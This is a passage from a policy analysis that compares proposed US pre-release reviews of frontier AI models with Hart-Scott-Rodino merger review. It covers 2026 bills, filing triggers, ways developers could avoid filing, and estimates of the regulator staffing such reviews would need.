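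A provider that gives the NSA no access before release could owe money for days it spends waiting for the agency. Suppose it opens the model to the NSA on day 30, keeps selling it during the testing, and receives the guidance on day 90. It would owe at least $9 million, including $6 million for the 60 days of waiting.

The clause is more likely a mistake than a ban on selling a model until the guidance arrives. Such a ban would bring the bill close to licensing, because the authority could block a release by staying silent. But the fine applies only to a provider that has failed to give access in the first place. The same part of the bill has other drafting errors, including a "new paragraph (4)" that is numbered (3) and a reference to the wrong subsection. A later draft could fix the problem by counting the days on which the model was available before the NSA had had access to it for 21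 days.

The right to cure weakens the penalty further. Before taking action, the Attorney General must notify the provider and give it seven calendar days to comply, which the provider does by withdrawing the model from the market and giving the NSA access. The bill doesn't say whether complying also cancels the fine for the days before the notice, but the heading "right to cure" suggests that it would. In that case, a developer could release a hosted model without telling anyone and, if the government noticed, take it down and start the 21 days then. It would lose some sales and annoy its customers, but it might pay no fine. A developer that had published the weights could not use the cure, because it could not withdraw them.

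### A House bill with a second stage

Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September, and he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer of a covered model would have to give the NSA access before first releasing the model and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would cover whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

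The House bill would give the NSA 30 days for its review, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If a developer opened its model on 1 March, the first period would end on 31 March and the extension on 30 April. Merging companies can shorten their second stage by answering quickly. The House bill sets the end by date instead, which is easier on the developer but removes the incentive to answer quickly.

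The bill differs most from merger law at the end of the review. The developer could generally deploy the model only after implementing the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead without doing so if the NSA failed to complete its review in time. By finishing on time, the NSA could therefore impose conditions without going to court, much as a licensing authority would. Because it would lose that power if it were late, its staffing matters far more than it does under Warner's bill, where the guidance is optional and the agency loses little by missing a deadline.

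Gottheimer argued in November that outside testing organizations could help developers but could not replace government reviews, because they lacked the capacity and the security clearances. He also wanted Congress to ensure that CISA had enough staff and money to help defend hospitals, water systems and local governments. Hospitals would need staff to install patches during a waiting period to benefit from it.

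### The proposals beside the HSR Act

The remaining proposals in the table are a bill and two company plans. The bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) and grew out of a 269-page draft they released in June. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, according to Capitol Releases' *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary could also suspend a model in an emergency.

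Anthropic published a framework in June and later gave members of Congress a draft bill based on it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes the bill's duties as testing, public reports and regular review by registered outside evaluators, with a federal judge deciding any request to halt a model. Unlike Anthropic's proposal, OpenAI's June blueprint would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory.

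| | Mandatory? | Length of wait | Second stage | Default outcome | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSR Act | Yes | Usually 30 days | Second request, then usually 30 days after the companies comply | The companies may close | A court |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None | The developer may release | None under the order |
| S. 5061 (Warner) | Yes | 21 days | None | The developer may release | None |
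| American AI Security Act | Yes | 30 days | One extension of 30 days | The developer may release if the NSA is late | The NSA, through recommendations the developer must generally implement |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes | Until the deadline for CAISI's evaluation | None known | The developer may release | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for frameworks, audits and reports | None known | None known | No deadline to pass | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
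| Anthropic's framework | Yes, for testing, reports and outside review | None known | None known | No deadline to pass | A court, at the Commerce Department's request |

Anthropic's plan, like the HSR Act, relies on a judge, but it seems to have no routine waiting period, so the government would have to learn of a danger from an evaluator or a report and then get to court in time. Warner's bill has a waiting period, but officials can only give advice at the end of it. The House bill is closest to the merger timetable, with a short initial review and a longer one where needed, but unlike the merger process, it lets the NSA set conditions itself.

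The proposals also differ on which agency should review models. The executive order and both access bills rely on the NSA, which has expertise in hacking but is a secretive military agency, while OpenAI's blueprint would use the civilian CAISI. The order does not name CAISI and gives the head of its parent agency only a consulting role. De Mooy writes that days after the signing, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The choice of agency affects how much outsiders could learn about the quality of the reviews.

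### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these bills by the start of December. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would have gone further than Warner's by imposing a legal duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state AI laws. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

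At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Warner in the Senate, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Warner had several AI bills, so the blocked one may not have been S. 5061. On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for legislation that included a federal role in testing, as Roll Call reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

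Democrats then won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their totals at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 or more in the Senate. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, so Warner, Gottheimer and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs. Warner may do so from a stronger position, since Crowell & Moring name him as a possible chair of the Intelligence Committee. They also caution that a Democratic Congress still has to deal with a Republican White House.

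Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Nothing reported about the rewrite suggests a waiting period.

Meanwhile, the administration was focusing on an accord with the companies. On 3 December its AI task force met six signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to have an outside auditor and an internal team checking the safety of its models. Each would also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January. None of the announced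 dates requires a company to wait before releasing a model.

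## What would trigger a filing, and how could developers avoid it?

A merger has one key date, the day it closes, when one company takes control of the other. A frontier model goes through several stages, so a legislature has to choose which of them requires a filing. The American proposals of 2026 already differ. The executive order counts back from release to trusted partners, Warner's bill from entry into commerce, and the House bill also covers substantially modified versions.

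### Six possible triggers

| Filing before | What a wait could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Weak security, before there is a model to steal | Dangerous abilities, which nobody can measure yet |
| First internal use | Harm from the developer's own use, and theft | Misuse that only a large number of outside users would discover |
| Release to partners | Misuse or leaks by the first outside users | Harm from internal use |
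| Public release | Misuse by ordinary customers | Harm from internal use and partner access, and jailbreaks that users find later |
| Publication of weights | Misuse that the developer can no longer stop | Harm from a hosted version already on sale |
| Substantial update | Abilities added since the last review | Growth through many small updates |

A waiting period before training would come too early for most purposes, because officials would be reviewing a plan before there was a model to test. They could check the developer's defences against theft and use the early notice to plan their own work, but a reporting rule could achieve most of that without a wait.

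Public release is the easiest date to verify, since anyone can see a new service open. But if it were the only trigger, a developer could sell a model to a hundred large customers for months without filing. Making the first access by any outside customer the trigger would close that gap. It would also delay partners who need early access to repair their own software, which is why the executive order provides for them. A legislature could give those partners access during the waiting period if they used the model only to find and fix weaknesses.

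Publishing a model's weights probably needs its own filing, even if the hosted version has already gone through review. Users who have the weights can remove safeguards that the developer would otherwise control from its own servers.

### Which developers would have to file

Merging companies can usually tell from their contract and accounts whether they must file. A training compute threshold would be similarly predictable for AI developers, who can estimate the number of operations before training starts. They would know months ahead that a filing is due and could plan for the wait.

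Compute is an imperfect trigger because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more of the capable models. An agency can usually change the threshold faster than Congress can, but ordinary rulemaking still takes several months to several years. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also warns that since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress would therefore need to give the agency explicit authority to change the threshold.

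Measured capability is closer to what officials worry about, but the developer learns the result late. Suppose it finishes a model on 1 March, plans to open its service on 15 March, and finds on 10 March that the model scores above the legal line. If it files that day, a 30-day wait ends on 9 April, more than three weeks after the planned opening. A cautious developer would file for every model that might qualify, so the office would receive many filings about unremarkable models. A less scrupulous developer might test as little as possible to avoid finding out. The executive order uses a classified benchmark, so a developer can't determine on its own whether a model is above the line.

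A test based on the developer's size or spending is predictable and spares small companies. But a small company can produce a dangerous model, for instance by further training one that a larger company has published. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how much the wording of such a test matters. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also those trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and required that a model both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At 2024 prices, the cost requirement excluded nothing, but as computing became cheaper, it would have exempted models as capable as those it originally covered.

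Another option is to cover models whose abilities officials don't yet understand. The Toxic Substances Control Act takes a similar approach to chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and anything not on the list counts as new. A similar rule for AI would stop covering models as they became familiar, which would limit the number of filings. However, someone would have to decide which models counted as familiar, and developers could not be sure of the answer in advance.

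Compute and capability thresholds probably work best in sequence. A fairly low compute threshold could determine who must test, and the test results could determine who must file and wait. Developers above the compute threshold would know from the start that they might have to wait, and could run early tests on unfinished versions of their models. However, developers just above the threshold would have to pay for tests even when their models turned out to have ordinary capabilities.

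### What happened when Congress raised the merger threshold

In 2001 Congress raised the HSR threshold to $50 million. Accounts differ on whether the old threshold was $10 million or $15 million, because the old test used both the smaller company's assets and the price of the deal. James and Muris (2002), then heads of the Antitrust Division and the FTC, reported that filings fell dramatically, to 2,376 in fiscal year 2001.

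In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used the change to study how companies behave when they no longer have to file. He looked at deals from 1994 to 2011, comparing those of a size that became exempt with larger ones that needed a filing throughout. In each group, he separated horizontal mergers, which join companies in the same industry, from all others. Horizontal mergers rose sharply among the newly exempt deals but not among the larger ones, whereas a general merger boom would have raised the numbers in every category.

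Notifications fell by 70%, and investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. In his online appendix, Wollmann (2018) estimates that there were 324 extra horizontal mergers a year. The companies bought in those mergers had sales of $53 billion to $61 billion over ten years, depending on the method of calculation. His main estimates hardly changed when he left out software companies or deals above $150 million.

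Before 2001 the agencies blocked only about 13 mergers a year, though they forced changes to others, so they can't have been stopping 324. Wollmann's explanation is that the prospect of review deterred some competitors from proposing mergers. A filing rule for AI might likewise have most of its effect before anyone files, by changing which models developers try to release and how well they prepare them. But competitors considering a merger feared a lawsuit, and a developer with nothing to fear from the review would have less reason to change its plans.

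Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that the higher threshold had increased merger activity but disputed the claim that the extra mergers were harmful. Wollmann had sorted companies by industry codes, which are often many times broader than the markets in which companies compete, so two companies with the same code may not be rivals. The data also could not separate harmful mergers from useful ones, as Wollmann had acknowledged.

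Later studies have looked for harm from unreported mergers, with mixed results. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann examined about 4,000 ownership changes at American dialysis centres, only about half of which had to be reported. When an acquisition would have left very little local competition, the FTC forced the buyer to sell centres in close to 90% of reported cases and almost no exempt ones. Patient survival fell by two percentage points, from 86%, after exempt acquisitions that sharply reduced competition. In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025) found that research spending was lower after unreported mergers than after reported ones. They studied publicly listed targets, for which companies have little room to adjust the price to avoid a filing.

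By contrast, *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement* (Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum, 2023) used the agencies' filing records to study 558 hospital mergers. It found that prices rose by about 5% on average, but found no evidence that unreported mergers raised them more. The paper suggests that insurers may have told the agencies about the worrying deals. This could also explain why the dialysis results differ, since a hospital merger is hard to hide, while a clinic worth a few million dollars can be sold without attracting attention. If so, compulsory notice adds most where outsiders would not otherwise notice anything. In AI, that is more likely with internal use and private sales to partners than with a public launch.

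No independent team appears to have repeated the 2001 study. Wollmann reproduced his main result in a follow-up, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*. He also found a similar rise among deals with no published price, which he had originally left out. These deals make up about 60% of the total.

Companies also size their deals to fall just below the threshold. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below it. A master's thesis summarized in Financial Forum found similar bunching among nearly 10,000 deals from 2004 to 2023. Wollmann writes in an appendix that the law forbids companies to adjust a price to avoid filing. The law firm HSF Kramer disagrees, reasoning that a deal priced below the threshold really is below the threshold. None of the enforcement cases the firm describes rested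 on the price alone.

Other deals escape filing because the threshold relies on the value of assets in a company's accounts, which leave out most intangible assets. *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (Kepler, McClure and Stewart, 2024) found that thousands of acquisitions went unreported for this reason. A compute threshold could likewise miss a model that is more capable than its training compute suggests.

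### Nvidia, Groq and the rule against avoidance

In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to license the technology of Groq, a smaller company whose specialized chips run finished AI models. Nvidia also hired Groq's chief executive, president and core engineers. Most accounts put the price at $20 billion, although The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* notes that Reuters gave $17 billion. Either price is more than 30 times the threshold above which a merger normally needs a filing regardless of the companies' size.

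Nvidia's deal with Groq needed no filing. Nvidia's licence was nonexclusive because Groq kept its cloud business and the right to license the same technology to others. The FTC office that handles HSR filings does not count a nonexclusive licence as an asset, and the HSR Act does not cover hiring.

Democratic senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia on 19 March that it had acquired Groq "in all but name". They asked whether it had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and cited the HSR anti-avoidance rule, 16 CFR 801.90. Under that rule, the agencies disregard any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" with the Act, and look at the substance of the deal to decide whether it needed a filing. When quoting the rule, the senators replaced "the act" with "antitrust law", which makes it look broader than it is, because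 the rule concerns the duty to file and wait, not the legality of the merger.

The agencies have rarely used the rule, and mostly against clear cases. HSF Kramer describes Canon's 2016 purchase of Toshiba's medical business. Toshiba needed the money by 31 March, too soon for a merger review, so Canon paid $6.1 billion for options and a single nonvoting share while a specially created company held the voting shares. Canon filed later and took control in December. Each company eventually paid a $2.5 million penalty. FTC staff then reduced the rule to whether the benefit that motivates the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing.

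HSF Kramer argues that the Groq deal does not break the rule. Nvidia used no hidden agent and did not pay early for a company it would take over later, and Groq still operates. HSF Kramer accepts that such a deal can harm competition. The answer to the FTC staff's question is less clear. The Next Web observed that Nvidia's public reply defended the deal's result but did not address why the deal took that form.

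The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny in its Groq deal, according to two unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*. One said the inquiry began shortly after the deal's announcement and that the department had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. Both said the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal. The department had reached no conclusion when the press reported the inquiry in September 2026. By then Nvidia had made a similar deal with Poolside, an AI company, paying $6 billion for a licence and hiring 109 of its staff.

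An anti-avoidance clause lets officials judge a disguised acquisition by its substance, but it is much weaker against a kind of deal that the law never treated as an acquisition. In an AI statute, such a clause could cover a public launch that the developer called a "test", but probably not internal use if the statute had excluded it.

### Four ways around an AI filing

A developer can stay under a compute threshold of 10^26 operations by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25, which gives up 1% of the compute and probably very little capability. It can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one that it never releases, so that the released model's own total stays low. A performance test like the one in the early version of SB 1047 addresses both methods, because it also covers models that perform like those above the threshold. However, it lacks the certainty that made compute attractive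 as a measure. Counting the larger model's compute as well would be more exact, but it requires detailed records, and a company that builds on somebody else's model may not know the figure.

A developer could avoid a rule that reviews only substantial updates by splitting a release into smaller updates. Suppose further training requires a new filing once it reaches 3 × 10^25 operations, the figure SB 1047 used for modified models, and a developer makes four updates of 10^25 each. No single update would require a filing, but the third would if the law counted all training since the last reviewed version. Merger law adds up a buyer's holdings in a similar way. According to HSF Kramer, the FTC warned the drug company Novo Nordisk in November 2025 that companies cannot escape review by dividing an acquisition into steps and filing at the end.

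Counting updates together toward a filing threshold would mean more filings for models that change often, and the waiting period could delay urgent repairs to a safeguard. The law could let developers install these repairs at once and file afterwards, but developers would then have a reason to describe other changes as repairs. A total based on training compute would also miss improvements that need no training, such as connecting the model to new tools.

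A developer can avoid every trigger tied to release by keeping a model inside the company, using it to write software or design the next model, and selling the results. This is the closest AI counterpart to the Groq deal, because the developer gets much of the benefit without the event that the law names. A statute can make internal use a trigger, but a developer has to run a model to test it, so a waiting period before any use would delay the test results that officials want. The waiting period would have to apply to a later step, perhaps giving the model to staff outside the testing team or connecting it to the company's working systems.

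Officials could not see either of those events from outside, so they would need to inspect records or rely on employees to report violations. The developer would also have to wait a month before using each new model in its own work. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk burden developers much less, but they give officials no time to act before that use begins.

A developer could avoid a rule that covered only sales to American customers by releasing its model abroad first. Someone using a hosted service in Canada could still attack computers in Ohio, and weights posted on a foreign website are immediately available everywhere. Warner's bill partly addresses this by including "foreign commerce". A fuller rule would apply to American developers wherever they first released a model, and to foreign developers before they served American customers. It would have to cover the whole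 corporate group, or a developer could avoid it by releasing through a foreign subsidiary.

A waiting period would hold back an American company while a foreign rival sold a similar model elsewhere, which would give developers a reason to base themselves abroad. Merger law has a comparable gap. The Next Web reported that Nvidia was in talks with Rebellions, a Korean chip designer outside the reach of US merger review. The gap is wider for AI because a foreign developer with no American business could publish its model's weights without notifying the US government, and Americans could download them the same day.

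## Could a small regulator review every filing?

Merger review gives some grounds for optimism that a small regulator could review every filing, because two antitrust agencies handle about 2,000 reported deals a year and look closely at only a few dozen. An AI office would receive far fewer filings, but it would probably have to look closely at a much larger share of them, which would mean testing models as well as reading documents.

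### Two thousand deals, forty-one second requests

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, companies reported 2,006 deals, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The agencies could have issued a second request in 1,944 of them. They cleared 189 for an initial investigation and issued second requests in 41. They took enforcement action against 18 deals, including two that companies had not reported. In five of the 18, an agency sued without first reaching a settlement. In the other 13, the companies settled, restructured the deal or abandoned it.

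These figures do not all cover the same deals, since a second request in September may lead to a lawsuit in the next fiscal year. But the proportions are fairly typical. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that wants lighter filing requirements, calculates that an average of 2.7% of deals received a second request between fiscal years 2004 and 2024.

Challenges are rarer still. ICLE counts 34 among the 2,031 deals reported in fiscal 2024, or 1.7%, while the FTC's announcement for that year gives 32 enforcement actions. For fiscal 2023, the FTC reported 28 actions by the two agencies together, from 1,805 deals. These totals are slightly uncertain, and the FTC once corrected its 2022 count from 24 to 23.

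Even so, the agencies need a large workforce. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* assigns 600 staff and about $213 million to competition work. The Antitrust Division expects the equivalent of 721 full-time staff in 2026, according to its budget tables. Both totals include staff who work on monopoly cases, and the division also prosecutes cartels, so the number reviewing mergers is smaller. Steptoe's *Antitrust Lawyer Migrations* reports that the division has told Congress that more enforcement has stretched its staff to the limit.

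### What happened when filings doubled

| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Second requests | Share of eligible deals | Early terminations granted | FTC staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,089 | 61 | 3.0% | 1,107 | 1,101 |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% | 861 | 1,128 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% | 417 | 1,123 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% | 5 | 1,119 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% | 0 | 1,217 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% | 3 | 1,292 |
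| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% | 265 | 1,225 |

The staff figures come from the FTC's staffing history and cover the whole agency, including consumer protection. Between fiscal 2020 and 2021, the number of reported deals more than doubled while the agency's staff fell by five.

On 4 February 2021 the agencies suspended early termination. They blamed an unprecedented volume of filings and the change of administration, according to Covington's *Early Termination of HSR Waiting Periods Temporarily Suspended* (2021). Two FTC commissioners objected the same day, writing in *Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson* (2021) that roughly half of all reported deals had been getting early termination. As far as they knew, the agencies had previously suspended it only during government shutdowns and for two weeks in March 2020, while setting up electronic filing. The commissioners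 denied that the premerger office was under strain and pointed out that filings had fallen about 70% since November.

They misjudged where filings were heading. Their 70% came from preliminary numbers, and in the final count, filings fell by about half from November to January. Companies then reported more than 260 deals every month from February to September. In August, the acting head of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, Holly Vedova, described a "tidal wave of merger filings" that was straining the agency's capacity, CFO Dive reported. That month the FTC began sending its warning letters to companies whose deals it had not finished investigating. Filings peaked in November 2021, at 575 deals.

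Second requests rose by 38% in fiscal 2021, while deals rose by 115%. In fiscal 2022, companies reported nearly twice as many deals as in fiscal 2020, but the agencies issued one fewer second request than in 2020. Most of the extra deals may have been harmless. But staff may also have passed over deals they would have pursued in a quieter year, and we can't tell from the published counts how much each explanation contributed.

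The agencies kept early termination suspended after the surge ended. Deals were back to 1,805 by fiscal 2023, yet the agencies granted no early terminations for filings made that year. The suspension puts little burden on an agency, because staff no longer have to decide before day 30, while companies with harmless deals have to wait. An AI office would be tempted to do the same whenever it got busy. A statute could guard against this by letting minor updates to a reviewed model go ahead after, say, ten days unless staff object.

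### What a developer would file

In their request for comments, the FTC and DOJ say they intended the longer 2025 merger form to help them spot troubling mergers and decide sooner whether to issue a second request. The court that vacated the form found that the agencies had not shown that its benefits outweighed its costs. ICLE, which had opposed the form, argues that a longer form burdens about 97 filers for every three whose deals get a closer look. It prefers voluntary access letters, which staff send to request specific additional material only when a filing raises questions.

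ICLE's argument is weaker for AI. If half of all models went to second-stage review, staff would use most of what a detailed form collected. Large developers also already put much of this information in system cards and safety reports. A reasonable first filing might have six parts.

| Part | What the developer would supply | What staff would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training compute, available tools, changes since the last reviewed version | Whether it is a new model or a minor update |
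| Test results | Scores on hacking, weapons and autonomy tests, with and without safeguards, and the effort spent on each test | How capable the model is, and how hard the developer looked |
| Safeguards | Filters, customer checks and monitoring, with the results of attempts to defeat them | Whether customers could reach the dangerous abilities |
| Security | Who can copy the weights, how the developer stores them, recent breaches | The risk of theft |
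| Release plan | Dates, partners, and whether the release is hosted or publishes the weights | Who would get the model, and whether the developer could withdraw it |
| Internal documents | Risk memos and presentations that senior managers saw before deciding to release | Whether the form matches what managers heard |

The last part borrows from merger practice. A developer writes its form for the regulator, but it wrote the memo to its chief executive for another purpose, probably before anyone thought about the filing.

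The effort spent on each test matters because a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave it too little time and no useful tools. If the form required only scores, developers would have an incentive to test badly.

### What would send a model to second-stage review

The office would need to publish its grounds for giving a model a longer review, so that developers could predict the wait. The obvious grounds are a score near a danger threshold, a large jump over the last reviewed model, and a plan to publish the weights. Limited testing, a recent security breach, or a memo that contradicts the notification form should also count. For a smaller doubt, staff could send the equivalent of a voluntary access letter and settle the matter within the first 30 days.

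The office could also test a random sample of the remaining models. If 15 of 30 models a year raised no concern on paper, a 10% sample would select one or two of them. This would discourage developers from understating risks in their filings, but it would reveal little about how often paper review misses a danger. Ten years of sampling would produce about 15 tests. Even if none of them found a danger, paper review could still be missing dangers in as many as 18% of the models it clears, at 95% confidence.

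### What the testers would need, and when the clock would stop

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that campaigns for more money for CAISI, explains why testing takes skilled people as well as computers. A model's best performance depends on its scaffolding (the software and tools around it), so evaluators have to try different setups. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because the score alone would not show whether the model solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty.

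For this work, testers would need a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, generous usage limits, access to the model's full reasoning, and quick answers from the company's engineers. Some tests also need a classified facility. CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers already support testing in classified environments, according to CDO Magazine.

An AI statute could pause the waiting period while testers wait for access, much as merger law does while companies answer a second request. Suppose a developer files on 1 March and the office asks for access on 25 March, which pauses the waiting period. If the access works by 4 April, a six-week evaluation ends on 16 May. If the developer takes until 25 April to provide it, the evaluation ends three weeks later, on 6 June, and the developer bears the delay.

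The clock should also stop if the developer takes the model offline or replaces it with a new version during the review. It should not stop when the office's testers are busy with another model, because then the office could lengthen any review by being short of staff.

### How many teams the office would need

Nobody knows how many filings a year a statute would produce. Thirty is a convenient assumption, equal to five from each of six developers. The average number open at once is the rate of arrival multiplied by the time each one stays open, a result known as Little's law:

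30 filings a year × (30 ÷ 365) years = about 2.5 open filings

The same calculation for mergers, with 2,006 deals a year, gives about 165 filings open on an average day. Even a very small AI office could manage to read the initial filings, since assigning three readers to each open filing would take seven or eight people on an average day.

Most of the staff would work on second-stage review. Suppose each evaluation occupies one team for six weeks. A team working all 52 weeks of the year could finish about 8.7 evaluations. If the office received filings for 30 models a year and sent 10% of them to second-stage review, it would have three evaluations a year, with an average of 3 × (6 ÷ 52) = 0.35 under way at any time. If it sent 50%, it would have 15 a year, with an average of 1.7 under way.

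On those averages, one team would be enough in the first case and two in the second. But filings don't arrive at even intervals, so queues can still form. A standard queueing formula, Erlang C, estimates the chance that every team is busy when a new evaluation is needed. It assumes that filings arrive at random and that evaluations vary in length around the six-week average.

| Share sent to second-stage review | Evaluations a year | Average under way | Fewest teams that could keep up | Chance of a queue with that many | Teams for a much lower chance |
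|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.35 | 1 | 35% | 2 (5%) |
| 50% | 15 | 1.7 | 2 | 80% | 4 (12%) |
| 100% | 30 | 3.5 | 4 | 72% | 7 (7%) |

At the 50% share, two teams could finish the year's work, but four in five models would have to wait for a team. It would take four teams to cut that to about one in eight, and they would be idle more than half the time. A finance ministry might consider that wasteful, although the teams could build new tests between evaluations.

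The number of teams needed depends as much on the length of each evaluation as on the share of models evaluated. Evaluating half the models for twelve weeks each would require as many teams as evaluating all of them for six weeks each.

### Three launches in three days

Assuming that filings arrive at random favors the regulator, because developers watch each other and have good reason to release a finished model in the same week as a rival. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, and OpenAI began giving selected customers GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to reports by 9to5Mac, iClarified and AFP. If 30 filings a year arrived at random, about one in 500 three-day windows would contain three or more.

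Some of these models might not have met a legal threshold. If all three had, and each developer had filed 30 days before launch, the filings would have arrived on 2, 3 and 4 August and overlapped for most of the month. Staff could read three filings at once. But if all three models had then gone to second-stage review at the start of September, and the office had only two testing teams, both teams would have been busy until mid-October. The third model would either have waited until late November for a result or reached its deadline without being tested.

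A developer could therefore lose six weeks to a rival by filing a day later. That would encourage companies to file early with half-finished tests, unless the office refused all incomplete filings. The office could also ask developers for a provisional filing date several months ahead, which they can usually give if the duty to file depends on training compute.

The merger agencies are less exposed to this because they handle many more filings. If filings arrived at random, the number open at once would typically vary by about 13 either way, or 8%, around an average of 165 at the merger agencies, and by about 1.6, or more than 60%, around an average of 2.5 at an AI office. A small office therefore needs proportionally more spare capacity than a large one.

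Merger filings also bunch around changes in the rules. Companies reported 213 deals in February 2025 and 75 in March, probably because many hurried to file before the longer form took effect on 10 February. An AI statute with a fixed starting date might set off a similar rush of releases just before that date.

### What CAISI could do now

IFP puts CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including $5 million from a temporary loan. It estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, then adds roughly 30% for other overheads, contractors and compute. Dividing a budget by those costs shows roughly how many people it could pay for.

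| Budget | Amount a year | Staff it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal 2026 | $15 million | About 33 |
| IFP's "limited" CAISI | $26 million | About 57 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | About 59 |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | $84 million | About 185 |
| Representative Obernolte's estimate | Close to $100 million | About 220 |

These estimates come from budgets, and the actual headcount could be quite different. Obernolte, who sponsors legislation to give CAISI a basis in law, gave his figure while discussing the agency's needs, as reported in FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

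If a team has eight people, which is a guess, the four teams needed for a 50% share would take 32 people, nearly everyone CAISI could pay for in 2026. Almost nobody would be left to read first filings, write standards or study Chinese models, which the agency also has to do. The $27 million request would pay for seven teams, with three people left over. With $84 million, seven teams would take less than a third of the staff.

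IFP based its estimates on the work the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI, and a compulsory review with legal deadlines would add to that work. IFP is also arguing for a bigger budget, so its figures may be too high. But that could not account for the whole gap between $15 million and what a 50% share requires.

CAISI's output looks more encouraging. According to CDO Magazine, it says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The government set up CAISI's predecessor in 2023, so that is between 13 and 20 a year, about what a 50% share would require. But it is unclear what counts as an evaluation. CAISI's published work includes assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. CAISI can test those without an agreement with the developer and without having to finish before a release date.

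CAISI has reportedly been ordered to stop publishing its findings, which would also make the quality of its work harder to judge. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, raised the reported order in a letter to two White House officials (Budd, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute is the closest foreign counterpart. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of the government budget that Britain spends on the institute. That comparison is not very useful here, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a bigger government. IFP also finds that $84 million would put CAISI on a par with similar organizations in absolute terms, which is a more relevant comparison. The EU's AI Office is a poorer guide to staffing, because it supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act without having to finish a review before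 each release.

Both access bills would use the NSA instead of CAISI. The NSA has a far larger budget but doesn't disclose how many people it could spare for this work.

Filing fees could pay for some of the reviews. The FTC expects $286 million from merger filing fees in fiscal 2027, about two-thirds of its budget. To raise $84 million from thirty AI filings, a regulator would have to charge an average of $2.8 million each, slightly more than the fee for the largest mergers.

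### Frontier models are already a selected group

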